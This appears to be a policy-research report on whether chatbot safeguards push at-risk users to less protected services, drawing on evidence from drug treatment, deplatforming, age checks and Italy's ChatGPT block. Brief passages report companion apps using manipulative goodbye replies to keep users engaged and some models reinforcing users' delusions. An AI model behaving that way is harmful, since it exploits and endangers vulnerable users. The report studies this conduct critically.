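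The best evidence comes from *opioid agonist treatment*, in which patients take a prescribed opioid, usually methadone or buprenorphine, that prevents withdrawal without the highs and lows of heroin. *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017) pooled 19 studies that followed patients over time. It reports deaths from any cause per 1,000 people per year.

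| Medicine | During treatment | After leaving treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Methadone | 11.3 | 36.1 |
| Buprenorphine | 4.3 | 9.5 |

The treatment probably does not account for the whole gap. Patients were not randomly assigned to stay or leave, and those who dropped out may already have been relapsing. Death rates were high in the first weeks of methadone treatment, so even a helpful substitute needs careful supervision. They were high again just after patients left, so ending a service abruptly may be dangerous.

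The evidence is weaker for supervised consumption sites, where people take their own illegal drugs with trained staff nearby. Marshall, Milloy and colleagues (2011) studied the first one in North America, which opened in Vancouver in 2003. Overdose deaths within 500 metres of the site fell by 35% after it opened, compared with 9% in the rest of the city. Staff can reverse overdoses that happen on site, but the sites' effect on deaths across a whole city is more disputed, because people take most of their drugs elsewhere. Caulkins, Pardo and Kilmer (2019), in *Supervised consumption sites*, point out that few studies have a good comparison group.

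### The case for keeping distressed users

The harm-reduction argument for chatbots is that a company can help only people who still use its chatbot. If it refuses to discuss suicide, or closes the account of someone who keeps raising the subject, it loses the chance to suggest a helpline later. That person may not have told anyone else, as most of the young advice-seekers in the survey by McBain and colleagues had not.

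Interviews suggest that refusals can hurt users. In *"It happened to be the perfect thing"*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for their mental health. Many described the chatbot as an "emotional sanctuary", and some felt rejected when a safety response interrupted them at a vulnerable moment. The participants still wanted safeguards, but better ones.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected accounts from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental-health crisis, often because they could not reach a professional or feared burdening someone they knew. The study's 16 mental-health experts considered contact with another person essential in a crisis. But giving only a helpline number to people who struggle to reach out repeats advice they have already found hard to follow. A chatbot might help more by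 discussing what stops them from calling, and the study recommends preparing users to contact another person.

How a safeguard interrupts a conversation may matter as much as whether it interrupts at all. Among the companion users described earlier, one resented ChatGPT's change of model, while another preferred Gemini's fixed warnings.

These studies show that some people feel hurt by refusals, but not how many then move to a less protected chatbot or whether they come to more harm there. The studies also recruited people who had used chatbots for support, many of whom had found it valuable. Someone who responded to a refusal by calling a friend, and then stopped using chatbots, would be unlikely to take part.

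### When keeping a user does harm

The comparison with drug services can make chatbot companies look more protective than they are. A nurse at a consumption site watches for one well-understood danger and has a medicine that reverses it. A chatbot company may not notice that a user is getting worse, and has no similar remedy if it does. The site does not profit when visitors take more drugs, whereas a companion app may earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas found that popular companion apps used manipulative replies to goodbyes to keep users from leaving, which did little to protect them.

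A permissive hosted chatbot can also cause harm. In the tests of delusional conversations, some hosted models reinforced delusions at least as much as the open-weight models did. Keeping a delusional user on such a model lets the company record the user's decline but doesn't prevent it. Someone who depends on a companion chatbot may also become more isolated with each month of warm, unrestricted conversation.

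In the earlier invented example, harm is 10 without a safeguard, 6 for people who stay with a strict service and 20 for people who leave it. If the strict service loses 10% of its users, the average harm is 7.4. A permissive service that kept everyone would do better only if its average harm were below that. It could protect people less than the strict service protects those who stay, but it would still need to remove more than a quarter of the original harm.

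The answer changes for users who are very likely to leave. If half of them would leave, the strict service produces an average harm of 13, more than even the unprotected chatbot's 10. As with opioids, the case for tolerance is strongest for the most dependent users and weakest for those who would simply stop or accept the safeguard. A company that relaxed its rules for everyone to keep a dependent minority could do more harm to the majority than it prevented in the minority.

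## Banned online communities and where their members went

Social media companies also faced a committed minority and a casual majority when they removed whole communities for hate or harassment. Researchers can sometimes see where the members went, because people who post in public often keep the same username on a new site. Most of these communities were hostile to others, and there is less research on communities of people with eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, who are more like at-risk chatbot users.

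### Reddit's 2015 bans

In 2015 Reddit closed several of its forums for harassment. They included r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked photographs of overweight people and had more than 150,000 subscribers, and r/CoonTown, a smaller and violently racist forum. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied 22,211 people who had posted in r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 who had posted in r/CoonTown. The researchers matched each person with a similar Reddit user who had not posted in that forum.

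| | Became inactive | Deleted account |
|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate members | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| Their matches | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| r/CoonTown members | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Their matches | 15.7% | 13.4% |

If no account is counted in both columns, each ban drove away an extra 11 or 12 of every 100 members. Most of the others kept using Reddit and posted about as often as their matches did.

Former members who stayed on Reddit used at least 80% fewer of the hate terms typical of the banned forums than matched users did. Some of that drop was inevitable, since the forums where they had used those terms were gone. More tellingly, Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no significant rise in hate speech in about 1,500 other subreddits where former members had at least doubled their posting. Members also set up copycat forums, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks.

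But the researchers also found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a rival site with looser rules, where a new version of the forum carried on. They concluded that Reddit's bans "likely did not make the internet safer or less hateful". This was a judgement, because they did not measure hate speech across both sites. Still, Reddit's own data would have looked like a success whether the hate had stopped or moved to another site.

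### Two communities that built their own websites

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examined two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who believed their looks would keep them single for life, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members from posting in r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. In both cases the forum's leaders set up a website and urged members to move there. The researchers collected posts from 120 days before each restriction to 120 days after it.

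| | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted on Reddit | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People who posted on the new website | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Usernames found on both | 8,651 | 286 |
| Posts and comments on Reddit | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Posts and comments on the new website | 2.67 million | 411,000 |

These counts put rough limits on the displacement rate. If only the people with matching usernames moved, the rate was 11% for The_Donald and under 2% for Incels. If everyone on the new websites came from the old forums, it was 48% and 13%. Either way, most people who had posted in the old forums did not post on the replacement sites, even though their leaders had built the sites for them. The counts exclude people who only read.

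The effect on activity depends on how one measures it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fitted trend lines before and after each restriction and estimated the sudden change between them. Daily posts fell by an amount equal to 55% of the earlier average for The_Donald and 73% for Incels. The number of new members also dropped sharply. But the totals in the table show little or no decline. The_Donald's website carried only about 10% fewer posts in its first four months than the subreddit had in its last four, and the Incels website carried 15% more. However, the protests after the killing of George Floyd probably boosted The_Donald's figures, and r/Incels had been growing so fast that it might have carried far more posts if Reddit had not banned it.

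Far fewer people were therefore writing nearly as much in total, mainly because the heaviest posters were the ones who moved. On Reddit, the average r/The_Donald user posted 37 times in the four months, while those whose usernames also appeared on the new website averaged 127 posts. For Incels, the figures were 20 and 320.

A typical matched member who moved posted about 40% less on The_Donald's website than on Reddit, and about 30% less on the Incels website. In both communities, the most active quarter of members fell to roughly a quarter of their earlier posting rate, while the least active quarter at least doubled theirs. Part of that contrast is probably a statistical effect, since people selected for a few unusually busy months tend to post less in the next few, and people selected for unusually quiet months tend to post more. Still, the figures give no sign that the bans made the core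 members more active. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* likewise found that people who moved from two banned subreddits to Voat generally posted less there, whether they had been heavy or light users.

Whether the movers became more extreme depended on the community. The researchers used software to rate the toxicity of posts that mentioned each group's favourite targets, such as "leftists" or "feminism". On The_Donald's website, the share of these posts rated as toxic jumped by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. Among Incels, the share did not clearly change. In the break-even formula, the same kind of restriction may have raised *c* for one community but not the other.

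### Parler and its ready-made substitutes

Parler was a social network popular with the American far right. Amazon stopped hosting it after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and it was offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data from people whom the market-research company Nielsen pays to let it track their devices. Unlike the Reddit studies, the study therefore includes people who read without posting, and it covers ten other fringe platforms.

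The researchers compared Parler users with similar people who used other fringe platforms but hardly used Parler. They looked at the chance that someone visited a platform on a given day.

| Change relative to the comparison group | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Visited Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Visited another fringe platform | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| Visited any fringe platform, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

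This is close to complete displacement. The estimates come from only 135 Parler users on computers and 209 on phones, so the study could have missed a modest overall fall. The study also covers a few weeks of exceptional political turmoil, when people had more reason than usual to look for a replacement.

The most likely reason for the difference from Reddit is that Gab, Rumble and Telegram already had many users and carried similar material, while the members of r/Incels had to start a website and hope that others would come. Reading also takes less commitment than posting, so some of the gap may exist because the studies measured different activities.

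Parler later adopted stricter rules. According to *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse (2023)*, existing users' posts then became less toxic on every measure, although users shared more links to unreliable news sources. Some people left for other fringe sites, which may explain part of the improvement. Parler's rule change resembles retraining a chatbot to give safer replies, whereas Amazon's decision to stop hosting Parler is more like shutting the chatbot down.

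### Casual and committed members

Facebook's removals of hate organisations show most clearly how differently the two groups can respond. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six operations in which Facebook removed several hundred core members of an organisation at once. Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, tracked 26,359 people who had seen or engaged with the removed members' posts and who kept their own accounts.

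Before the removals, these people viewed an average of 4.9 pieces of hateful content a day. Afterwards they viewed nearly half a piece less, a fall of about 10%, and the loss of the removed members' own posts accounted for only part of the drop. The people who had paid least attention to the organisation improved most. The quarter who had viewed its posts most often saw and wrote more hateful content at first, but within two months their exposure had fallen too.

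That later fall is hard to interpret because Thomas and Wahedi measured only what happened on Facebook. A devoted follower who found the organisation again on Telegram and stopped looking for it on Facebook would count as an improvement.

The split between casual and core members was starker at Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment. In 2022 campaigners persuaded several internet companies to stop serving it, and it was intermittently offline for weeks. HackerNoon's *How Hard Is It to Deplatform Online Hate Communities*, which reproduces a study of the episode, reports that the forum's traffic and activity settled at about half their previous levels. Roughly 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core members. If core members had made up 10% of the forum before the disruption, they would have been 30% of the old users who remained. The disruption also attracted many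 new users, who became increasingly toxic in their first weeks.

After a ban, casual users tend to drop out, while committed ones tend to persist, at least for a while. This is mostly a good outcome when the banned community is a hate forum, because casual users are the people its members hope to recruit. It is less reassuring for chatbot safeguards, since the most committed users may also be the most at risk.

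How completely a company excludes someone may also affect how much they use the alternative. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media (2023)* compared Gettr users who had been banned from Twitter with Gettr users who were still on both networks. Gettr has looser rules than Twitter. The two groups were alike in most respects, but the banned users were more active on Gettr and more likely to stay there. The comparison covers only verified accounts, which tend to belong to well-known people with an audience. If the pattern holds for chatbots, someone whose account is closed will rely more on the replacement than someone who loses only role-play.

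### Eating-disorder tags on Instagram

In 2012 Instagram tried to make posts that promote eating disorders harder to find by blocking searches for some tags and putting warnings on others. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that people got round the restrictions by misspelling the tags, for example writing "thyghgapp" for "thigh gap". *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) found that altered spellings became more common over time in a set of more than two million posts.

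Posts under the altered tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's own summary of the research. The full headline includes the claim that banning words "makes it worse".

The evidence supports the first half of that headline better than the second. People who were already more unwell may have been the keenest to keep posting and so the most likely to learn the new spellings. In that case, the restriction separated them from less unwell users without making anyone sicker. The studies had no similar platform without the restriction for comparison. They also counted posts, so they missed the casual users whom the restriction had the best chance of helping, such as a teenager who searched for a blocked tag, found nothing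 and gave up.

The users in this case did not have to leave Instagram. Like the ChatGPT user who wrote "glow" for "love", they evaded the filter, so the company could still see them but its word list no longer matched what they wrote. The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and putting links to help organisations on the results page, or having the search box suggest recovery-related terms. Either change would give people less reason to invent new spellings, though the researchers had not tested whether it would lead anyone to seek help.

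### A suicide forum blocked in Britain

Britain is conducting the most direct test so far of restricting a community of suicidal people. In April 2025 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating an American-run forum that hosts instructions for suicide and posts encouraging it. Ofcom does not name the forum, but cites the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, for reports linking it to more than 130 UK deaths. Bereaved families put the number at 164 or more, according to the foundation's *Ofcom fines online suicide forum £950,000 after campaign by survivors*. A link to the forum does not show that the person would otherwise have lived, but coroners have cited the forum in several cases.

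The forum resisted for more than a year. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025), a case page with regular updates, records the main steps:

- On 1 July 2025 the forum began blocking visitors with UK internet addresses. Its landing page at first promoted ways round the block, and it removed them after Ofcom intervened.
- In November 2025 the charity Samaritans found a copy of the forum at another address that people in the UK could open directly. That copy soon went offline.
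- In May 2026 Ofcom found that registered UK members could still get in without a VPN, a service that can hide which country a person is in.

Ofcom (2026) fined the provider £950,000 on 13 May. The forum then closed the route that registered members had used to get in. In its latest update, on 20 July, Ofcom (2026) wrote that the forum's block now keeps out the "vast majority" of UK users who do not use a VPN, though a very small number of existing members can still get in for technical reasons. The provider had not paid the fine by then. Major search engines have removed links to the forum. Ofcom has no further legal options, because the forum now keeps most UK visitors out and British law does not cover its users elsewhere.

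*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that Ofcom's chief executive told MPs in October that companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Online Safety Act, and that four sites had blocked the UK.

Nobody has published a measurement of the block's effect. Ofcom wrote in October 2025 that the block had made people in the UK less likely to encounter the material, which is very plausible, but it has given no figures for UK visits before and after, for VPN use, or for where former visitors went. The broadcaster LBC found that the forum had spread beyond its website into gaming spaces, which the block would not reach. Any effect on deaths will be slow to appear in the statistics because inquests can take many months, and even 164 deaths over several years would be hard to detect in a national total of several thousand suicides a year.

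The block stopped a first-time visitor in July 2025, but as late as May 2026 it did not stop a person with an account. Stopping newcomers is still a real benefit, because a newcomer may be looking for the forum during a short crisis. But an existing member has had longer to absorb the forum's instructions and encouragement, and has friends there who can pass on a new address.

Researchers could count posts by members who describe themselves as British, before and after each change to the block, and check whether the same usernames appear elsewhere. Coroners could also record which websites and chatbots a person used in their last weeks, which would show any move from the forum to something else.

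### Whether a chatbot user needs a community

No member of a banned community can rebuild it alone. Someone who moved to the Incels website early found few people to talk to, and Reddit users who set up copycat forums lost them before many people had joined. Facebook's approach of removing all the leaders at once also makes regrouping harder, because it leaves nobody to tell the others where to meet. A chatbot user does not have these difficulties, because the replacement chatbot answers immediately whether or not anyone else has moved.

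For this reason, the Parler case is probably a better guide to hosted chatbots than the Reddit ones. Parler users had several similar services available and could switch individually, and almost all of the activity they lost on Parler reappeared elsewhere. The low displacement rates for The_Donald and Incels may be due in large part to the difficulty of moving a whole community, which chatbot users don't face. People with a chatbot companion are a partial exception because they too lose something that a new service cannot fully replace. Some Chinese users, for example, found their companions cold after transferring them.

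However, many chatbot users need other people to tell them where to go. RedNote users shared export tools and tutorials when Chinese companion apps shut down, and developers found former Character.AI users by advertising on Reddit. Someone who wants a local model may need even more help. Communities that provide this help can face the same measures as any other, including bans.

Restricting these communities would probably slow newcomers most. Instead of banning a subreddit, Reddit can *quarantine* it, which removes it from search results and shows visitors a warning. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them (2024)* reviews earlier research which found that quarantines reduced activity, especially the arrival of new members, but did not make the remaining members less hostile for long. The paper itself found that removing influencers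 reduced the attention they got across the internet as a whole. That could matter for role-play platforms such as OpenCharacter, whose founder paid TikTok influencers to promote it. Neither measure would affect a person who already has a working local model.

These measures would also have drawbacks. People often use the forums where they recommend unrestricted models to warn each other about bad apps and comfort someone who has lost an AI companion. When Replika removed erotic role-play, forum moderators posted the helpline numbers. Closing such a forum could scatter its most attached members to private Discord or Telegram groups, where outsiders would not see that they were in trouble. If the names of particular models were filtered, users would probably misspell them, as they did with filtered terms on Instagram.

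A narrower measure would remove only the advertising, such as developers' posts offering an app without age checks to teenagers who have just lost access to another. The next time a large chatbot shuts out minors, Reddit could remove these posts in some forums but not others and compare how many people in each group later mention having moved elsewhere.

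## Age checks and national blocks on websites

Members of a banned forum have to find a new place to meet before they can continue, but someone who faces an age check on a pornography site can open another site within seconds. They can also stay on the same site and get past the check, for example with a false birth date or a VPN, which is *evasion* rather than displacement. The distinction matters for chatbots because a teenager who passes as an adult on ChatGPT still gets its crisis responses, and OpenAI can still see the conversation. A teenager who moves to a role-play platform may lose both protections.

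### Pornography laws in the United States

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring websites with more than a third pornographic content to check that visitors are adults. Twenty-five states had age-check laws in force by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld one of them. Pornhub, one of the two largest sites, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked everyone in nearly all the other states with these laws. The other, XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

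Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google searches to study how people reacted. They needed to know what would have happened without the laws, so they used a *synthetic control*, an artificial comparison state built from states that had no such law. For Louisiana, they gave each of those states a weight, so that the weighted average matched Louisiana's earlier searches as closely as possible. The effect of the law is then the average, over the weeks after it began, of:

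Y(Louisiana, t) − Σ w(j) × Y(j, t)

*Y* is the volume of searches in week *t*, and *w(j)* is the weight given to state *j*. The main results, which cover many states with different starting dates, come from a related method that estimates the trends the states share and how strongly each state follows them.

| Search term | Change over the first three months |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
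| VPN | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

Lang and colleagues had registered their predictions and main method in advance, and the results pointed the same way when they varied the method.

### Why searches do not count people

These figures measure Google searches and do not show how many Pornhub users moved to XVideos. Google scales each search term to its own peak, so a 51% fall for one site and a 48% rise for another can represent very different numbers of searches. Regular visitors may type in a site's address without searching for it. Someone who searches for a VPN may only want more privacy, or may give up before installing one. More than half of the extra VPN searches came in the first month, which could reflect brief curiosity or people who installed a VPN and had no need to search again.

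VPNs also distort the figures for Pornhub. Google works out where people are from their internet address, so when a Texan connects through another state, their searches drop out of the Texas data and interest there appears to fall. Google does not break searches down by age, so the study cannot show what minors did.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided several of these problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 US internet users. Software on the panellists' devices recorded their visits even when they used a VPN. The researchers compared devices in states where Pornhub had restricted access with devices in states where it had not, or had not yet. For every 100 hours that people had been spending on the 25 most-used adult sites, the table shows what happened to those hours one to two months after access was restricted.

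| Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|
| Already on sites that ignored the law | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, probably through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

The laws therefore affected only half of the time people spent on these sites. People continued to spend about 60% of that half there by evading the restrictions, moved about 20% to other sites, and stopped spending the remaining 20%. Nearly all the time that moved went to XVideos and its sister site XNXX, and Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites. Time on the sites that ignored the law rose by only about a fifth, much less than searches for XVideos did.

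The formula for Character.AI's ban leaves out people who evade a restriction. If one hour of use moves to another service for every hour that stops, the restriction reduces harm as long as stopping an hour prevents more harm than moving an hour adds. Moving from Pornhub to XVideos may add little harm because the two sites work in much the same way. The same ratio would be more worrying if people were moving from ChatGPT to an unrestricted model.

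However, total hours are a poor guide to the number of people visiting. Among devices that visited adult sites, the heaviest-using third averaged 36.8 minutes a week and the lightest third 0.13 minutes. If every device in the lightest third had stopped, total time would have fallen by less than half a percent. The laws could therefore have deterred many casual visitors with almost no effect on the total.

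The panel also included only adults. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers might cut back less too. But the fall was larger on computers in households with children than in those without, which suggests the opposite.

### Britain's checks since July 2025

Since July 2025, British law has required pornography sites to use effective age checks. British adults could prove their age and keep using the sites, unlike most of the Americans who lost access to Pornhub. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), the ten most popular sites had all introduced checks by June 2026, as had 64 of the top 100.

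Traffic fell sharply at sites that introduced age checks when the law took effect. The Independent reported that Pornhub lost 31% of its unique visitors in one month. Average traffic stayed about level at the 17 sites Ofcom examined that never introduced checks, although ten of them gained visitors, including one that went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. The missing visitors therefore did not all move to the unchecked sites in this sample. Some may have used VPNs, which the traffic estimates can miss, or gone to sites outside the sample. Others may have visited fewer sites or stopped visiting them altogether.

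Between October 2025 and March 2026, Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14. In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography site, and half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Most visits (87%) lasted less than 30 seconds. A visit may not have involved any pornography, because it can consist of only an age-check page.

The other children reached at least one site without an age check. Such sites were easy to find through search engines. When Ofcom tried general pornographic search terms on Google in May 2026, a third of the first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked UK visitors.

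Only five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier round before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub visited 25 sites. Five children are far too few to estimate a rate of displacement to other sites.

As in the American data, a few people can account for most of the use. One child spent more time on pornography sites than all the other children in the study combined, so Ofcom left that child out of the averages and reported on the child separately.

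The British rules also require social media companies to protect children from material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In late 2025, 73% of children aged 11 to 17 remembered seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 70% before the rules took effect. These figures also cover bullying and violent content and rely on children's imperfect memories, but they are a more direct indicator of harm than the number of age checks children pass. Some platforms estimate age from behaviour, as ChatGPT does, and Ofcom thinks their software may have missed large numbers of children.

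### Australia's age limit for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Children who get around the limit face no penalty. eSafety (2026), the country's online safety regulator, reports that platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December. That figure does not show how many children lost access, because one child can have several accounts or open a new one.

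eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the limit began and again about three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. But the share who had used at least one of these platforms in the past four weeks fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because some platforms work without an account.

Out of every 100 children in the survey, 37 had an account both times. Another ten no longer had one but still used the platforms, and only three had given up both. Half of those who kept an account said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, so many had not needed to evade anything. Their accounts gave an age of 16 or over in 37% of cases, and only 7% said they had used a VPN.

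Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and also found that most under-16s were still using the platforms. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account, and between 9% and 29% reported using someone else's, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the limit does not cover. If use would otherwise have risen among younger teenagers too, the limit reduced their use by slightly more than the observed fall.

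The evidence of displacement is weaker. In eSafety's survey, the share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who used Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. The survey had no comparison group, so these changes may not have been caused by the limit. How often children used AI chatbots and companions did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, but most children still had social media, so they had little reason to look for a replacement.

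Compliance may also have fallen over time. In *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) found that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying four months after the limit began, but only about 5% were two months later. Teenagers said they would comply only if two-thirds of their peers did. Giving up a chatbot does not cut teenagers off from their friends, so they should feel less social pressure to evade a chatbot's age limit.

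### Italy's block of ChatGPT

The closest test of a block on a hosted chatbot came in April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. The same authority had acted against Replika two months earlier. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell at first but quickly recovered, while the use of tools to bypass the block rose.

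*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week of the ChatGPT block. The estimate covers only that week to limit the effect of VPNs. Programmers who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN still count as blocked, so the average understates the effect on those who lost access. If half of the programmers had bypassed the block without losing any productivity, the 8.7% average would mean a 17.4% fall among the rest.

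Programmers' output could have recovered in several ways. Some programmers probably evaded the block, since people were sharing instructions online. Others may have moved to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on OpenAI's technology. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) notes that Copilot remained available. Others may have gone back to working without a chatbot. Output figures cannot separate these responses, so even this direct test does not provide a displacement rate.

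At-risk users would probably respond to a block differently from programmers, who are used to installing software, have deadlines to meet, and can ask a colleague for help without embarrassment. A person in a suicidal crisis may not have the energy to set up a VPN, or anyone they feel able to ask. A companion chatbot is also harder to replace than a coding assistant, because programmers can test whether a substitute writes working code.

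Getting round the block would also have done limited harm, because an Italian who used a VPN returned to the same ChatGPT with the same protections.

### Whether leaky checks are worth having

An age check that many people evade can still stop those who aren't trying to get past it, such as children who would otherwise come across pornography by accident. *Young People's Perspectives on Age Verification for Online Pornography in Australia* cites a median age of 13 for first viewing pornography on purpose, and notes that many children come across it by accident when they are younger. But accidents explain only some of children's visits. Ofcom found that 62% of the children in Britain who visited pornography sites had used a search engine immediately before at least one visit.

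Children can also come across things on a chatbot that they weren't looking for. A child who asks for homework help might end up in a romantic role-play. An age check could prevent that even if it didn't stop a teenager who is determined to find a virtual partner. It would do less for people who start a conversation because they are already suicidal.

Opponents of age checks object to the loss of privacy. The EFF, a US digital-rights organisation, warns that the checks could make surveillance a normal condition of taking part online. Adults may be especially reluctant to prove their identity to a chatbot they want to talk to about suicide. Using a VPN to evade the checks can also put people at risk. The Phoenix Center, a US policy research organisation, points out that some VPNs, especially free ones, have serious privacy and security problems. Evasion can leave parents knowing less about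 what their children do online. Among Australian children who used social media, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the age limit began.

Checks can also reward companies that ignore the law. Ofcom found that fewer of the top 100 pornography sites had checks than in January 2026, because sites without them were becoming more popular. Enforcement can partly counter this. Of the 88 adult services that Ofcom had investigated by July 2026, 73% had introduced checks or blocked UK visitors.

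Even a fairly private age check may put people off if they do not trust it or cannot be bothered to complete it. Louisiana's system was unusual because it could confirm that a visitor was an adult without telling the site who they were, yet Lang and colleagues found that searches for Pornhub fell sharply there too.

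## Protections that reach beyond the hosted chatbot

An age check on ChatGPT doesn't protect a teenager who has already moved to a role-play platform. But that platform still depends on app stores, payment firms and model suppliers, any of which could set conditions for serving it. Hosted chatbots could also give people less reason to leave. Researchers have tested very few of these measures on at-risk users.

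### Making restrictions easier to accept

If a restriction removes only the risky features of a chatbot, most users still have a reason to keep using it. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission that advises Virginia's legislature, proposes doing this through default settings. By default, chatbots would flatter users less, avoid imitating human feelings and decline romantic conversation. Users could change these defaults if they made an account. Minors' settings would start at the strictest level, and parents could adjust them.

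Because adults who wanted a companion could keep one, few would need a substitute. But a lonely or delusional adult could change the settings just as easily, and the account would record the change. JCOTS also acknowledges that there is little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. The proposal would probably lower *m*, the share who move, but its effect on *b*, the harm to those who stay, is uncertain.

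When a company has to take something away, it can warn people first. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 26 people interact with an AI companion that ended either suddenly or after a warning. People who were warned felt less loss, especially less sadness. The warning accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss that remained after statistical adjustment (p = 0.011).

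The warning seemed to help most where people had formed a stronger bond with the companion, reducing their sense of loss by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the others. However, if the participants were spread evenly, each of the four groups had only six or seven people, and either figure could easily be wrong by a full standard deviation. A companion met in an experiment is also very different from one that someone has talked to every night for two years. The reported results don't show whether anyone looked for a replacement.

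A warning also gives people time to find a substitute. In the earlier illustration, where people take 30 days on average to set one up, about 21% would have one ready after a week's notice and 63% after a month's. Longer notice could therefore ease the loss but also raise the displacement rate. Whether a higher rate is bad depends on where people go and whether the company uses the time to connect them with someone who can help.

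Data export has the same drawback, because it gives users much of what they need to rebuild a companion on a less protected service. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi download their conversations when it turned to business customers, and the maker of Moxie, a robot for young children, released OpenMoxie to keep the robot's basic functions working as its cloud service closed. Do and colleagues count both as practical help, which was associated with a smaller rise in loneliness on companion forums. But they grouped exports with refunds, farewell conversations, access to old models and mental-health resources, so it is unclear which of these helped.

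A planned ending might reduce users' wish to rebuild their companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues searched 307,717 posts from five companion forums for accounts of endings. Users who thought a change could be reversed got stuck trying to fix their companion, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. This may be because people who choose to leave are often ready to. Even they can suffer, though. One married man who deleted an app because it was taking over his life wrote that he felt "empty".

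No major platform has a deliberately designed ending for its AI companions, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who designed some prototypes. In one, the companion looks like a cloud and has a limited lifespan that the user knows about from the start. A forum summary, *[Paper] What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, lists further suggestions, including a gradual "sunset mode" and chat exports that people can read. The designs draw on research into grief, but a company would have to compare them with an ordinary shutdown to learn whether fewer people look for a replacement. Users who are told that the ending is final may start looking for one sooner.

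Handing a user over to a person is the most direct form of help, but it can also be the most alarming. One of two bills that Virginia's legislature considered in 2026 would have required companies to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental-health crisis. Such a rule gives anyone who fears a police visit a strong reason to use a local model. A company could instead offer to connect the user to a helpline. This would reach fewer people but also drive fewer away.

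### App stores

SpicyChat, a role-play platform, was removed from Apple's App Store, and copies already installed on iPhones later stopped working. Do and colleagues report that users had to move to the web version and complained about the inconvenience. The researchers rated this as one of the less disruptive changes because users kept the same companions. Some casual users may have given up, but the researchers did not count them.

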